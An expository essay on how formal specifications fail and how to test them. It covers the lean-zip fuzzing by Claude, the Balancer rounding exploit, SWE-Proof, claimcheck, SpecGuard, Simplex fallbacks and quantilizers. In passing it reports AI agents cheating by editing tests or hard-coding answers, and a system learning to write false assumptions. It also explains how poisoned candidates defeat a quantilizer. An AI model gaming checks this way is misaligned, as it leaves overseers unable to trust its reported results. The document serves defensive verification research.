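decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

This specification is weak by itself, because two functions that return the data unchanged would satisfy it. The library's other proofs cover the compression format and presumably rule that out.

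In April 2026 the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported an attempt to break the library. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, the AI agent doing the testing, wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed altered inputs to a target and watch for crashes, and found two faults after about 19 hours and 105 million runs.

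One bug was in the part of the library that reads ZIP archives, and nobody had proved anything about that part. An archive's header gives the size of its contents. A 156-byte file could give a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the library would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the given size with the size of the file.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum came to 23. The program could then write far more than 23 bytes into the reserved space and corrupt its own memory. Lean's release note of 14 April 2026 reports a fix, with extra checks so that similar overflows cause a crash instead of memory corruption. A malicious archive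 can presumably still crash the program unless the library checks the size stated in the archive.

No proof was wrong, although the blog post's title suggests otherwise. The runtime is separate from Lean's kernel, so this fault, unlike the bug behind the false Collatz disproof, gave no reason to doubt any theorem. The post itself shows how easily people misjudge what a proof covers. It describes the stripped-down library as "purely the verified code" but later explains that the archive reader had no theorems.

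The tests found no memory faults in the code that Lean generated from the library, which the post calls the more remarkable result. This is good evidence for writing such software in Lean, but weaker evidence for the value of the proofs. Claude's assessment credited Lean's type system, which protects programs even when no one has proved theorems about them. The post also doesn't report running the same tests on a C library for comparison.

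### Balancer V2 and properties that were true but too weak

Balancer is an exchange for digital tokens that runs as a set of programs on several blockchains. Each of its pools holds two or more kinds of token, and anyone can swap one kind for another at a price the program calculates. People who deposit tokens receive shares in the pool. On 3 November 2025, attackers drained many of the pools. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total loss at over $125 million, including losses from other projects built on the same code. About $45 million of this has reportedly been recovered.

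The security company Certora had verified these pools in 2022, and its own account, Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), states what it proved:

- All users' shares together never exceed the total that the pool has on record.
- Nobody can create new shares without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

Neither property stops someone from taking assets out through swaps. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 coins and has issued 100 shares, so each share is worth 10 coins. If a series of swaps removes 100 coins, both properties still hold because the swaps create no shares and leave the record of shares correct, but each share is now worth 9 coins.

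The attackers exploited a rounding error. When a trader asked for a fixed amount of a token, the program rounded that amount down before calculating the price, so it charged slightly too little. Rounding 1,000,000.9 down to 1,000,000 is an error of less than one in a million, but rounding 9.9 down to 9 is an error of 9%. The attackers first made the pool's balances very small, which turned a negligible discount into a large one. The programmers knew about the rounding and wrote in a code comment that its impact "is expected to be minimal".

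Certora names two further properties that would have caught the fault. Swapping a token for another and back should never yield more than the trader started with, and no operation should reduce the value of a share. A prover checking these would have flagged even a loss of one unit, because it checks every possible amount and makes no exception for small ones. Somebody would still have had to take the warning seriously, and the comment suggests that they might not have. The model was also a problem, because Certora had simplified the pool's arithmetic to make the proofs manageable, and it now says that this can hide small rounding errors that build up.

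According to Certora, the error broke the rule of thumb that rounding should always favour the exchange. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) argues that the rule is no longer sufficient. The rule applies to single rounding steps, so it is hard to use when one rounded number feeds into several later calculations. The property about swapping back and forth avoids this difficulty because it concerns what the trader ends up with.

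Version 3 of Balancer sets an explicit rounding direction for every calculation. Certora proved the property about swapping back and forth for this version, but only on a simplified pool, because the full program was too complex for its prover. Certora sells verification, so it has an interest in blaming the failure on missing properties, but it admits that the new rule doesn't exclude every exploit. Another security company, OpenZeppelin, had also audited Balancer V2, but Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) say that its audits covered versions from before the vulnerable feature existed.

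### Which effects these attacks show

For these cases, the question about *D* (the range of situations the specification's writer had in mind) and the question of whether the failure depends on a search have different answers.

| Case | Was the situation in *D*? | Would harm be likely without an attacker? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WPA2 | Yes, the standard repeats message 3 because messages get lost | No | Adversarial |
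| TLS 1.3 | Apparently not, if the designers pictured fixed roles | No | Extremal, with an adversary |
| lean-zip's archive reader | Probably not, since no real archive holds exabytes | Hardly ever | Extremal, with an adversary |
| lean-zip's runtime | Not applicable | Hardly ever | Neither, because the trusted base failed |
| Balancer V2 | No, the programmers expected the rounding to be negligible | Only tiny losses | Extremal, with an adversary |

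WPA2 is the least obvious adversarial case, because radio noise alone can destroy message 4, and the client then reuses packet numbers just as it would in an attack. The reuse does no harm unless somebody is recording the traffic. The 2005 proof by Changhua He and colleagues was meant to allow for such disruptions, and they say it holds for a variety of strategies for recovering from failures.

Balancer is a case of model insufficiency. The same rounding rule applies to all amounts, but ignoring it is a good approximation only for large ones.

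### How much the proofs prevented

Defenders of verification can reply that nobody in these cases broke a proved property while its assumptions held. WPA2's session keys stayed secret, and *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) notes that password guessing was the only known attack on the handshake for more than a decade. Certora's account contains no evidence that anyone created Balancer shares from nothing.

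There is also some evidence from compilers. In a 2011 study cited in the blog post about lean-zip, Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a proof that its output behaves like the source program. They found faults in its front end, which was unverified at the time, and none in its verified optimisation passes.

This pattern is partly true by definition, because if a proof is valid and its assumptions hold, any remaining fault must lie outside what was proved. The compiler result does show that the proof's assumptions were realistic enough to hold up under heavy testing, which no theorem could have guaranteed. But the number of remaining faults and the harm they can do matter more to a user than whether they lie inside the verified part.

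In *selfie attack*, a post to a mailing list for protocol designers, Kobeissi (2019) defends the work on TLS. He finds it unsurprising that the proofs missed the reflection attack, because they targeted other kinds of attack with much more damaging consequences. That is a sensible use of limited effort, but someone who reads that TLS 1.3 has been verified cannot tell which attacks the researchers prioritized. The reflection attack also broke mutual authentication, which is the main reason for using a pre-shared key.

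A simple calculation illustrates the value of removing most faults. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable faults, all equally hard to find, and attackers need a month on average to find the first. If verification removes 95 of them, the average wait rises to 20 months. The blog post argues that AI is making such searches much cheaper. If they also become 20 times faster, the average wait falls to one month for the verified program and a day and a half for the unverified one. The calculation treats all faults as equally harmful, but Balancer's rounding error was clearly more harmful than most.

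## Testing a specification by attacking it

The attackers in the last section found gaps after people had come to rely on the proofs. The owner of a specification can run the same kind of search beforehand. This is like ordinary testing, except that the specification is under test and the test cases are programs, some that it should accept and some that it should reject.

1. Confirm that a system known to be good verifies.
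2. Confirm that a system known to be bad fails.
3. Make small changes to the good system and count how many of the changed versions still verify.
4. Have attackers write systems that verify and violate the intent.
5. Have someone who hasn't seen the requirement translate the specification into plain language, and compare the translation with the requirement.
6. Repair whatever these steps reveal, and start again.

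The order matters because each step makes the next one easier to interpret. If the good system doesn't verify, the failure of a bad one means little, since the specification may reject everything. If no input meets the precondition, both systems verify, and a vacuity check would also detect the problem.

| Step | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Good system | A specification that excludes wanted behaviour, which is not a Goodhart effect |
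| Bad system | An ordinary mistake inside *D*, the situations the writer had in mind |
| Small changes | Ordinary mistakes, and roughly how often a careless error would get through |
| Attackers | Adversarial effects, and failures that an optimiser would find |
| Translation | Missing requirements and unexpected preconditions, which can lead to extremal failures |
| Repetition | A regressional effect, if the specification had survived only because its writer tuned it to the old attacks |

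### Small changes to a sorting routine

The insertion step of insertion sort compares the new number x with the list's first entry, y. If x ≤ y, x goes in front. Otherwise y stays in front and x goes into the rest of the list. Inserting x into an empty list gives a list containing only x. The table shows changes made one at a time, assuming a verifier that finds a proof whenever one exists.

| Change | Output for 3, 1, 2 | Specification: in order | Specification: in order and a permutation |
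|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the comparison | 3, 2, 1 | fails | fails |
| Return an empty list when inserting into an empty list | empty | verifies | fails |
| Drop y whenever x goes in front of it | 1, 3 | verifies | fails |
| Use < instead of ≤ | 1, 2, 3 | verifies | verifies |

One small change can turn a correct sort into the program that always returns nothing. Three of the four changed versions verify under the weaker specification, which should make its writer suspicious. Only the version with the change to < verifies under the stronger one. That change is harmless for plain numbers, because equal numbers are interchangeable, but it reverses the order of records with equal sort keys. A person has to decide whether the specification is missing a clause, because that depends on what the sort is intended to do.

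Real verifiers complicate the count because they also reject correct programs when they run out of time. Running a rejected version on a few inputs and comparing the outputs with the specification can show whether it is wrong in many cases.

Researchers have tested specifications this way for some years. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Endres and colleagues that scored a postcondition by how many buggy versions of a program it rejected. It also notes that AlphaVerus, the system that learnt to write false assumptions, includes a step that tries to write a trivial program satisfying each specification. This step attacks the specification directly instead of making random changes to a good program. Small changes stay close to the good program, so they may miss a short program that looks nothing like it.

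### How SWE-Proof tests its specifications

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) applied most of these steps to the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bug reports and requests from real Python projects. Each issue comes with an official fix and hidden tests. For each issue, an AI agent that could see both wrote a specification, a reference implementation that mirrors the fix, and a second implementation that contains the original bug. It did this separately for Nagini (a verifier for Python), Velvet (a programming language embedded in Lean) and Lean itself. A fourth version, called EARS, states the requirements in structured English and has nothing to verify.

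The specifications cover only the functions that the fix changes. If these functions call others, the specification may need axioms, which are assumptions about what the called functions do. For example, a specification for drawing a chart assumes that one called function returns every point in its original order. A false axiom could let an incorrect program pass verification, so the team ran the real functions on generated inputs and looked for violations of the axioms.

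A specification enters the benchmark only if it passes a series of checks, which the paper calls gates. Most counts in the table also include a second set of 266 larger tasks.

| Gate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The implementation with the original bug must fail | All 1,709 failed (some issues have several) |
| At least 80% of the slightly changed implementations must fail | 25,163 of 25,457 failed |
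| Axioms must agree with the real functions | No violation in 25.7 million observations |
| The reference implementation must agree with the repaired project | No disagreement on about 188 million inputs |
| Right and wrong programs written by attackers must get the correct verdict | All 23,482 did |
| Attackers must fail to find a wrong program that verifies | 2 specifications out of about 3,000 broken and 2 undecided, none of them released |

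Other gates check that the reference implementation passes verification, that the proof is complete, that the official fix passes the hidden tests, and that the specification doesn't reveal the fix.

The paper gives the rejection rate for small changes as 99.17%, leaving out 83 versions that it lists as neither rejected nor verifying. Counting them lowers the rate only slightly, to 98.8%.

When an attack succeeded during construction, the specification went back for revision, so the table describes specifications after repair. The low number of broken specifications therefore doesn't mean that the agents wrote good ones at the first attempt. Looking for faults also took more computing time than proving. Verifying the released specifications took 8.4 hours, while checking the 23,482 labelled programs took 87 hours.

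### Twenty attacks on a one-line fix

One issue concerned Django, a framework for building websites. When Django deletes an object from its database, it normally clears the object's identifier in memory. A faster method for simple objects skipped this step, so a deleted object kept its identifier. The official fix adds one line.

The Nagini specification for this line gives the program permission to send exactly one deletion request. If the database carries out the request, the program receives a receipt naming the object and the number of rows removed, and it must clear the identifier. If the database rejects the request, the program receives a different receipt and must leave the identifier unchanged.

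An earlier version of the specification was too weak. Attackers found two wrong programs that passed verification, including one that ignored the result of the deletion and queried the database for its latest count instead. In practice this would take an extra query, and the fast method is meant to avoid such queries. Rather than add a clause against each trick, the builders rewrote the specification so that the program has no permission to read the database's own counts, which excludes all programs of this kind.

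Attackers then submitted twenty programs against the new version:

| Aim of the attack | Programs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the identifier never, or only sometimes | 2 | both fail |
| Get a count by reading the database's records, inventing it or using another object's receipt | 5 | all fail |
| Send more than one deletion request, or send it for the wrong object or database | 4 | all fail |
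| Report a refusal that didn't happen, or raise an unrelated error | 4 | all fail |
| Clear the identifier before the deletion | 2 | one fails, one verifies |
| Avoid finishing, or forge the permission | 3 | two fail, one can't be translated for the verifier |

The program that passed verification clears the identifier first and restores it if the database rejects the operation. To check whether this exposed a gap in the specification, the team turned the program into a real patch for Django. The patch passed the one test that had failed because of the bug and all 40 tests that had passed before, so the specification correctly accepted the program.

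The same comparison can show whether a rejection was justified. For example, one rejected program returned the number of deletions reported by the database, and when it was applied as a real patch, it failed an existing test that requires exactly one query. Without this comparison, an attacker told to break a specification will report many correct programs as holes, and a specification that rejects everything will look excellent.

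To guard against that last possibility, the team added a false statement at the point where the reference implementation returns and confirmed that verification then failed. If verification had still succeeded, either the preconditions would have been contradictory or the program would never have reached that point, and the attacks would have shown nothing.

### What a correct specification was worth

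Ma and colleagues then gave the issues to Claude Opus 4.8, whose patches passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of them. A language-model auditor searched for inputs on which these patches were wrong. A counterexample counted only if it failed with the model's patch and passed with the official fix. The audit lowered the success rate to 58.2%.

The audit overturned 134 of the 425 patches that passed the tests, or 31.5%. The paper describes the difference as 26.8% of the passing patches, but it is 26.8 percentage points of all 500 issues. The exact number is somewhat uncertain because one appendix contradicts the main results by saying that nobody had run this audit. For a similar audit of another run, the paper says in one place that 29% of the passing patches were overturned and in another that 32% were.

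The next table shows how extra help changed the share of issues whose patches passed the hidden tests.

| What the model was given or told to do | Share passing |
|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% |
| Write a specification and verify code against it | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification, which also reveals the location | 94.0% to 96.2% |
| Correct requirements in structured English | 97.8% |

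Supplying a correct formal specification raised the rate to about 95%, and the location alone can explain roughly three of the ten points gained. Some of the rest probably comes from information missing from the issue, since whoever wrote the specification had seen the official fix. That advantage can be large. In one issue from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the reporter complained that a probability threshold could exceed 1 and suggested capping it at 1. The maintainers set it to infinity instead, and the hidden tests require infinity. The benchmark's specification also requires infinity, because one faithful to the report would accept code that fails the tests. The paper discloses this case and similar ones.

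The result for structured English also suggests that the content of the requirements helped more than their formality. The paper does claim an advantage for formal specifications under stricter grading, where their success rate stayed near 94% while that of English ones fell to 80.0%. However, the two groups faced different checks. Auditors looked for counterexamples to the patches written from English requirements. With a formal specification, the model had to verify a separate implementation, and language-model judges decided whether the patch behaved the same way as that implementation. Such judges approved 99.5% of the submissions they reviewed. Running the same counterexample audit on both groups would have made the comparison fairer.

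On 242 of the larger tasks, the formal specifications didn't raise the model's pass rate. It passed the tests on 61.2% of them unaided, 55.8% to 59.9% with a formal specification, and 73.1% with English requirements. Ma and colleagues suggest that the formal specification led the model to focus on one part of a larger change. Auditing the unaided patches also lowered their pass rate far more on these tasks, from 61.2% to 17.4%.

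### Specifications that cover only part of the task

In a separate experiment, the model had to write a specification and a program that satisfied it, without a patch. Three language-model auditors judged each specification on five properties, and it passed if a majority accepted all five. The table averages the results for Nagini, Velvet and Lean.

| Requirement | Share failing |
|---|---|
| The specified functions cover everything the issue asks for | 42.5% |
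| A correct program can verify | 13.1% |
| No wrong program can verify, as far as the specified functions go | 3.9% |
| The preconditions allow every legitimate input | 3.1% |
| The axioms are true | 1.9% |

About 56% of the specifications passed, ranging from 46.0% for Nagini to 61.4% for Lean. The most common fault was a lack of faithfulness. Suppose an issue asks a program to read dates with two-digit years and write them with four-digit years. A model might specify the reading perfectly but leave the writing unspecified. No changed version of the reading function would verify, so the specification would do very well when tested by small changes, but a program that wrote every date wrongly could still meet it.

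The audit rejected 92% of the specifications written alongside patches that failed the hidden tests, and 51% of those written alongside patches that passed. If 15% of patches fail, a rejected specification is weak evidence against its patch, since only about 24% of patches with rejected specifications fail, but an accepted one is fairly reassuring, since the failure rate is then about 3%.

The three auditors were language models, but nearly all of their votes in the specification-writing experiment drew on at least one result from a verifier or from the real code. All three agreed on 82% of the specifications in that experiment. Their agreement shows consistency more than accuracy, because auditors of the same kind can misread an issue in the same way. In Verus-SpecGym, GPT-5.3-Codex approved a quarter of its own faulty specifications, which is a reason to have people check a sample of the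 auditors' verdicts.

### Translating a specification back into English

A reader who knows that a specification is supposed to describe sorting tends to think it does. Claimcheck, a tool by Amster and colleagues, tries to avoid this by dividing the work between two language models. One translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and the other compares the translation with the requirement without seeing the specification.

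In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array *a*. The specification defines the result as `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, a range that excludes its upper end. The translation describes the result as all the elements "except the last one", and the second model immediately detects the mismatch, which a person skimming the formula could easily miss.

To measure error rates, the team collected 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. They made 1,380 of the pairs disagree, mostly by altering the formal statement. They also rewrote 1,029 of the matching formal statements without changing their meaning, for example by adding a double negation, so that a tool couldn't score well just by detecting edits.

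The table compares claimcheck with a single model that sees both texts. Both methods had a list of harmless rewrites. The false-alarm rates for Lean follow from the published averages.

| | Mismatches missed | Matching pairs wrongly disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, one model | 7.7% | 14.4% |
| Dafny, claimcheck | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| Lean, one model | 4.1% | about 30% |
| Lean, claimcheck | 11.6% | about 13% |

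Claimcheck's average score is higher than the single model's in all four languages, but on Lean it nearly triples the share of mismatches missed. For someone about to rely on a proof, a missed mismatch is usually worse than a false alarm, so the single model may be the better choice on Lean. Running both and investigating every mismatch either one reports would miss fewer mismatches but produce more false alarms.

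Hiding the requirement from the translator seems to matter. When the translator could see it, the share of mismatches that the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. The benefit of translating depends on the model doing the comparison. With the strongest one tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the two-step method scored within about a point of a single call with the list. In that test the second model also saw the specification, a variant that is somewhat weaker with the standard model. An earlier study cited in the paper found that translating back did worse than direct comparison on Lean statements written by models.

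An alarm's usefulness depends on how common bad specifications are. Amster and colleagues report that the vericoding benchmark's builders read their specifications by hand and found about a tenth of them too weak. Suppose 100 of 1,000 specifications are defective and the Dafny error rates apply. Claimcheck would flag about 94 of the defective ones and 75 of the good ones, so a little over half of the alarms would be genuine. It would leave about 831 specifications unflagged, of which five or six would be defective.

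These rates apply to short statements damaged by simple rules. In Isabelle, 92% of the damaged statements assert the opposite of the original. A specification that covers only part of a large task may be harder to detect, and one that an adversary wrote to read well could be harder still. The comparison also cannot detect anything missing from the requirement itself.

### Checking the tests against the description

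People often judge systems by running a test suite, but the tests may be wrong too. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that looks for tests that contradict the description of a coding task. The tool is meant to run before an AI agent starts work, because agents given contradictory tasks often cheat by editing the tests or hard-coding the expected answers.

One AI agent turns the description into a Lean specification without seeing the tests. Another translates the tests, and a third connects the two. If they disagree, Lean checks a proof of

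¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

which means that no program f satisfies both. For example, a Django function should write years with four digits, so year 1 becomes 0001. Someone has changed a test to demand 001. The specification computes 0001, the test demands something else, and Lean can confirm the conflict by calculation.

The researchers altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks to contradict the task descriptions. The last row of the table shows a simpler method, in which GPT-5.6 Sol judges each task five times and the majority decides. The last column shows each method's results on the unaltered tasks.

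| Method | Conflict found | Found with a Lean proof | "No conflict" | Inconclusive | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| Majority of five judgements | 60.2% | none | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

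The paper's headline figures of 72.8% found and 51.1% proved come from different models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard wrongly cleared far fewer tasks than the majority vote but found slightly fewer conflicts, because it called a third of the tasks inconclusive. A user who treats "inconclusive" as a warning would flag about 92% of the altered tasks and about 24% of the unaltered ones. Of 22 real conflicts from GitHub, SpecGuard found nine and proved eight of those, missed one, and reached no conclusion on twelve.

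A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the agents translated the description and the tests correctly. A Lean expert examined 60 of the proofs and found that 52 used faithful translations, 2 used weak ones and 6 used spurious ones. All 30 proofs from Fable 5 and Opus 5 used faithful translations, while Kimi K3 produced 4 of the spurious ones and GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other 2.

One proof was vacuous. In a task for the plotting library Matplotlib, saving a figure should succeed, but the altered test required an error. The agents' model of the program could not represent an error, so the connecting code marked the test as failing regardless of what it required. Lean then proved that the test fails. The conclusion happened to be right, but the same proof would have worked for any test.

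The second step of the procedure would detect such a proof. If someone replaces the altered test with the original, which agrees with the description, the proof of a conflict should fail. If it still succeeds, it is not evidence about the test.

### What 300 failed attacks establish

Suppose attackers make 300 independent attempts to break a specification and all of them fail. Let p be the chance that one such attempt succeeds. The largest p that is still compatible with this result at the usual 95% level satisfies

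(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 0.00994, or about 1%. For large numbers of attempts, dividing 3 by the number gives nearly the same answer.

If the rate is 1%, an optimiser with 1,000 equally good tries will almost certainly succeed, just as a large search through the 10,000 programs nearly always returned an unwanted one. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. The table shows what happens at several rates.

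| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that 300 attempts all fail | Chance that an optimiser succeeds within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 9.5% |

The middle row is the most worrying because the 300 attacks would probably find nothing, but the optimiser would probably succeed. To be 95% confident that an optimiser with 1,000 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, a team would need about 58,400 failed attacks. The number of attacks needed grows in proportion to the optimiser's tries, so a team that runs fewer attacks than the optimiser has tries can't get this assurance just by counting failed attacks.

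The attempts also have to be independent, and attacks by one language model rarely are. If the 300 attacks were 15 variations on each of 20 ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, they amount to only 20 attempts, and the upper bound is about 14%. The Django specification withstood 19 attacks that reached the verifier, which would give an upper bound of about 15% if they were a random sample. But the attackers deliberately tried different approaches, which makes these attacks more informative than 19 random attempts, though there is no formula for how much more.

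The calculation covers only attackers like those in the test. Ma and colleagues say the same of their own clean results, which show only that a particular attacker with a particular budget failed. A stronger model might succeed more often, and a person with something to gain might try attacks that no attacker in the test considered. Every attack on the Django specification was a program submitted to the verifier, so none could reveal a fault in the compiler or harm that the verifier's language can't express. For 22 of the 266 larger tasks, the builders couldn't write an adequate specification in any of the three formal languages, mostly because the change only renamed or moved code.

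Repairing a specification restarts the count of attacks, because its writer has now seen the old ones and their failure is no longer evidence about attacks that nobody has tried. The old attacks are still worth rerunning to confirm that the hole is closed, and SWE-Proof keeps them for this purpose. A team that wants a fresh estimate needs new attackers who haven't seen the earlier attempts, and it should decide how many attacks to run before looking at the results.

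## Limiting harm when a specification is incomplete

A specification can have a gap even when attacks fail to find one, so anyone who deploys a verified system should plan for the possibility that it will satisfy the specification and still do harm. The precautions in the table can reduce that harm even if nobody knows where the gap is.

| Precaution | Effect on extremal failures | Effect on adversarial failures |
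|---|---|---|
| Monitor the assumptions and hand over to a simpler controller when one fails | Helps if somebody listed the assumption and a sensor can measure it | Contains a hijacked controller, but an attacker may falsify the sensor readings |
| Search less hard | Favours familiar behaviour, but doesn't help if new conditions make every candidate fail | Limits the harm an optimiser can do, unless an adversary supplies the candidates |
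| Permit only well-understood states | Excludes unfamiliar situations, at a cost in usefulness | Leaves less to exploit, except for effects that the specification never mentions |

### Handing control to a simpler system

The car in the braking example could drive safely on ice if it measured its grip and slowed down. The Simplex architecture extends this kind of run-time monitoring to controllers in general. It dates from the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It combines an unverified advanced controller with a backup that performs less well but is proven to keep the system safe. A verified decision module switches control between them.

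The decision module has to determine when the backup can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup, started there, keeps the system in recoverable states from then on. The module must switch to the backup before the system leaves the set of recoverable states. A common method is to shrink this set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the time between checks, and to switch once the state is outside the smaller set.

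Suppose a learned controller fills a 1,000-litre tank at up to 20 litres per second, and the backup closes the valve. Closing takes five seconds, during which the flow falls steadily to zero, so another 50 litres enter. With the valve fully open, the recoverable states are therefore those with at most 950 litres in the tank. If the decision module checks once a second, up to 20 litres can enter between checks, so it must switch to the backup whenever the tank holds more than 930 litres. The proof that the tank never overflows assumes nothing about the learned controller, so it holds even if an attacker controls it.

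The decision module can also return control to the advanced controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this once the system is safe and stable. In a tank that people draw from, returning control at 929 litres could make the two controllers alternate every few seconds, so an engineer might wait until the level has fallen to 800.

The guarantee fails if the monitor measures the wrong quantity. Suppose the level gauge measures pressure at the bottom of a 1,000-litre tank and converts it to litres of water. Petrol weighs about three quarters as much as water, so when the tank is full of petrol, the gauge reads 750 litres and the decision module never switches. A float would have shown the true level, which is a reason to monitor an important assumption with two sensors that work in different ways.

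It also fails if the monitor reacts too late. If dirt makes the valve take ten seconds to close, 100 litres enter instead of 50, and a switch at 950 litres ends in an overflow. If the computer is busy and checks only every five seconds, the tank can go from 930 litres to overflowing between two checks. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller, and that the backup and the decision module must run correctly.

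An attacker can cause the first kind of failure deliberately. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a drone design in which both controllers receive the same sensor data, so false data would mislead the backup too. An optimiser can make errors in the boundary matter more even without false data. A controller rewarded for keeping the tank as full as possible would hold the level just under 930 litres all day, whereas a cautious human operator might stop at 800 and never discover that the valve had become slow.

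Engineers disagree about how much to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach, which puts most of the effort into verifying the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. This is easier if the backup is simple, like the predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre that Auto GCAS uses to keep fighter jets from flying into the ground. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes another, which assumes nothing about the backup. It checks the controllers' proposed commands at run time, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s despite sometimes issuing unsafe commands.

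Checking at run time takes computing power that a small device may not have. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), some designs fall back on a stored safe manoeuvre if the check doesn't finish in time. Others look only one step ahead and compare the result with conditions calculated beforehand. These checks are fast, but they depend on the accuracy of the earlier calculation. If it was too restrictive, the backup takes over more often than necessary.

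The backup should also rely on weaker assumptions than the system it replaces, because otherwise the same event can disable both. This happened on Ariane 5, whose backup unit ran the same software as the main one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sketches an automated car that follows this principle. Monitors check whether the car is still in the conditions it was designed for. If it isn't, a backup system takes over. The backup's specification covers only core safety, and its model relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

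In software, the backup is often to refuse to continue. A check that no packet number repeats under the same key would have stopped the attack on WPA2, because the client could have dropped the connection instead of encrypting. But somebody has to think of the check, and in TLS 1.3 nobody had written down the assumption that failed. Some harm also happens too quickly for a backup to take over. For example, a secret can't be taken back once it has been sent.

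### Searching less hard

A system's owner can also limit harm before the system runs, by being more careful about how a tool chooses it. A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed in a 2016 paper, starts from a base distribution that people trust, such as the programs that competent programmers would write for a task. It ranks the candidates by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary optimiser.

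Let P(a) be the probability of candidate a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The candidates in the top fraction have a total base probability of q. Dividing each of their probabilities by q makes them add up to 1, and all other candidates get zero, so

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every a

If candidate a does harm h(a), which is never negative, multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding over all candidates gives

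expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under P

This argument doesn't use the score, so the bound holds however poor the score is. With a base rate of 0.5% unwanted candidates, the probability of selecting one is at most 5% at q = 0.1 and at most 50% at q = 0.01. In the example of the 10,000 programs, where the 50 unwanted ones also scored best, the probabilities equal these bounds because the top 1,000 and the top 100 both contain all 50. At q = 0.005, the top-scoring group contains only the unwanted programs.

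Keeping the best of n draws limits expected harm in a similar way, because no candidate's chance of being chosen is more than n times its base probability. Taylor's quantilizer chooses higher-ranked candidates on average for the same limit on harm. If the owner accepts a tenfold increase in expected harm, the best of ten draws ranks on average in about the top 9%, and the quantilizer's choice in about the top 5%. MIRI reports Taylor's proof that no strategy with the same limit on harm does better than a quantilizer.

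The bound also makes testing easier. Ruling out failures under a large search required tens of thousands of failed attacks, but testing a quantilizer requires only the base rate of unwanted candidates, which random sampling can measure. If 300 randomly drawn candidates are all good, the base rate is probably below 1%, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 then produces an unwanted candidate at most about 10% of the time. This assumes that the inspectors can recognise unwanted candidates.

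The calculation is unreliable if an adversary can shape the base distribution. Suppose an attacker plants code in a model's training data so that 1% of the model's candidates are the attacker's, and designs them to score higher than any others. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then picks the attacker's code every time. The theorem still holds, since its bound is now 1% divided by 0.01, or 100%, but an owner who measured the base rate before the attack would not know that it had changed. A quantilizer is therefore much better protection against an optimiser than against somebody who can influence its candidates.

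Repeated use weakens the bound too. Suppose some harm occurs only if a system takes a particular action three days in a row, and the base distribution gives that action a 1% probability each day. The probability of harm is then one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise each day's probability to 10%, which makes the harm 1,000 times as likely. Choosing among complete three-day plans would limit the increase to a factor of ten, but such plans are harder to collect and compare.

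Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides a candidate's true performance into the score that the designer wrote down and a remainder that the designer left out. Taylor's guarantee also requires an upper limit on the remainder. Without one, large hidden benefits can conceal large hidden harms. If a tenth of the base candidates do £100 of damage that the score omits, and another tenth do £100 of good that it omits, the average looks harmless, but the top tenth by score could consist entirely of the damaging ones. Carey proves that plain imitation gives the best guarantee when there is no such limit.

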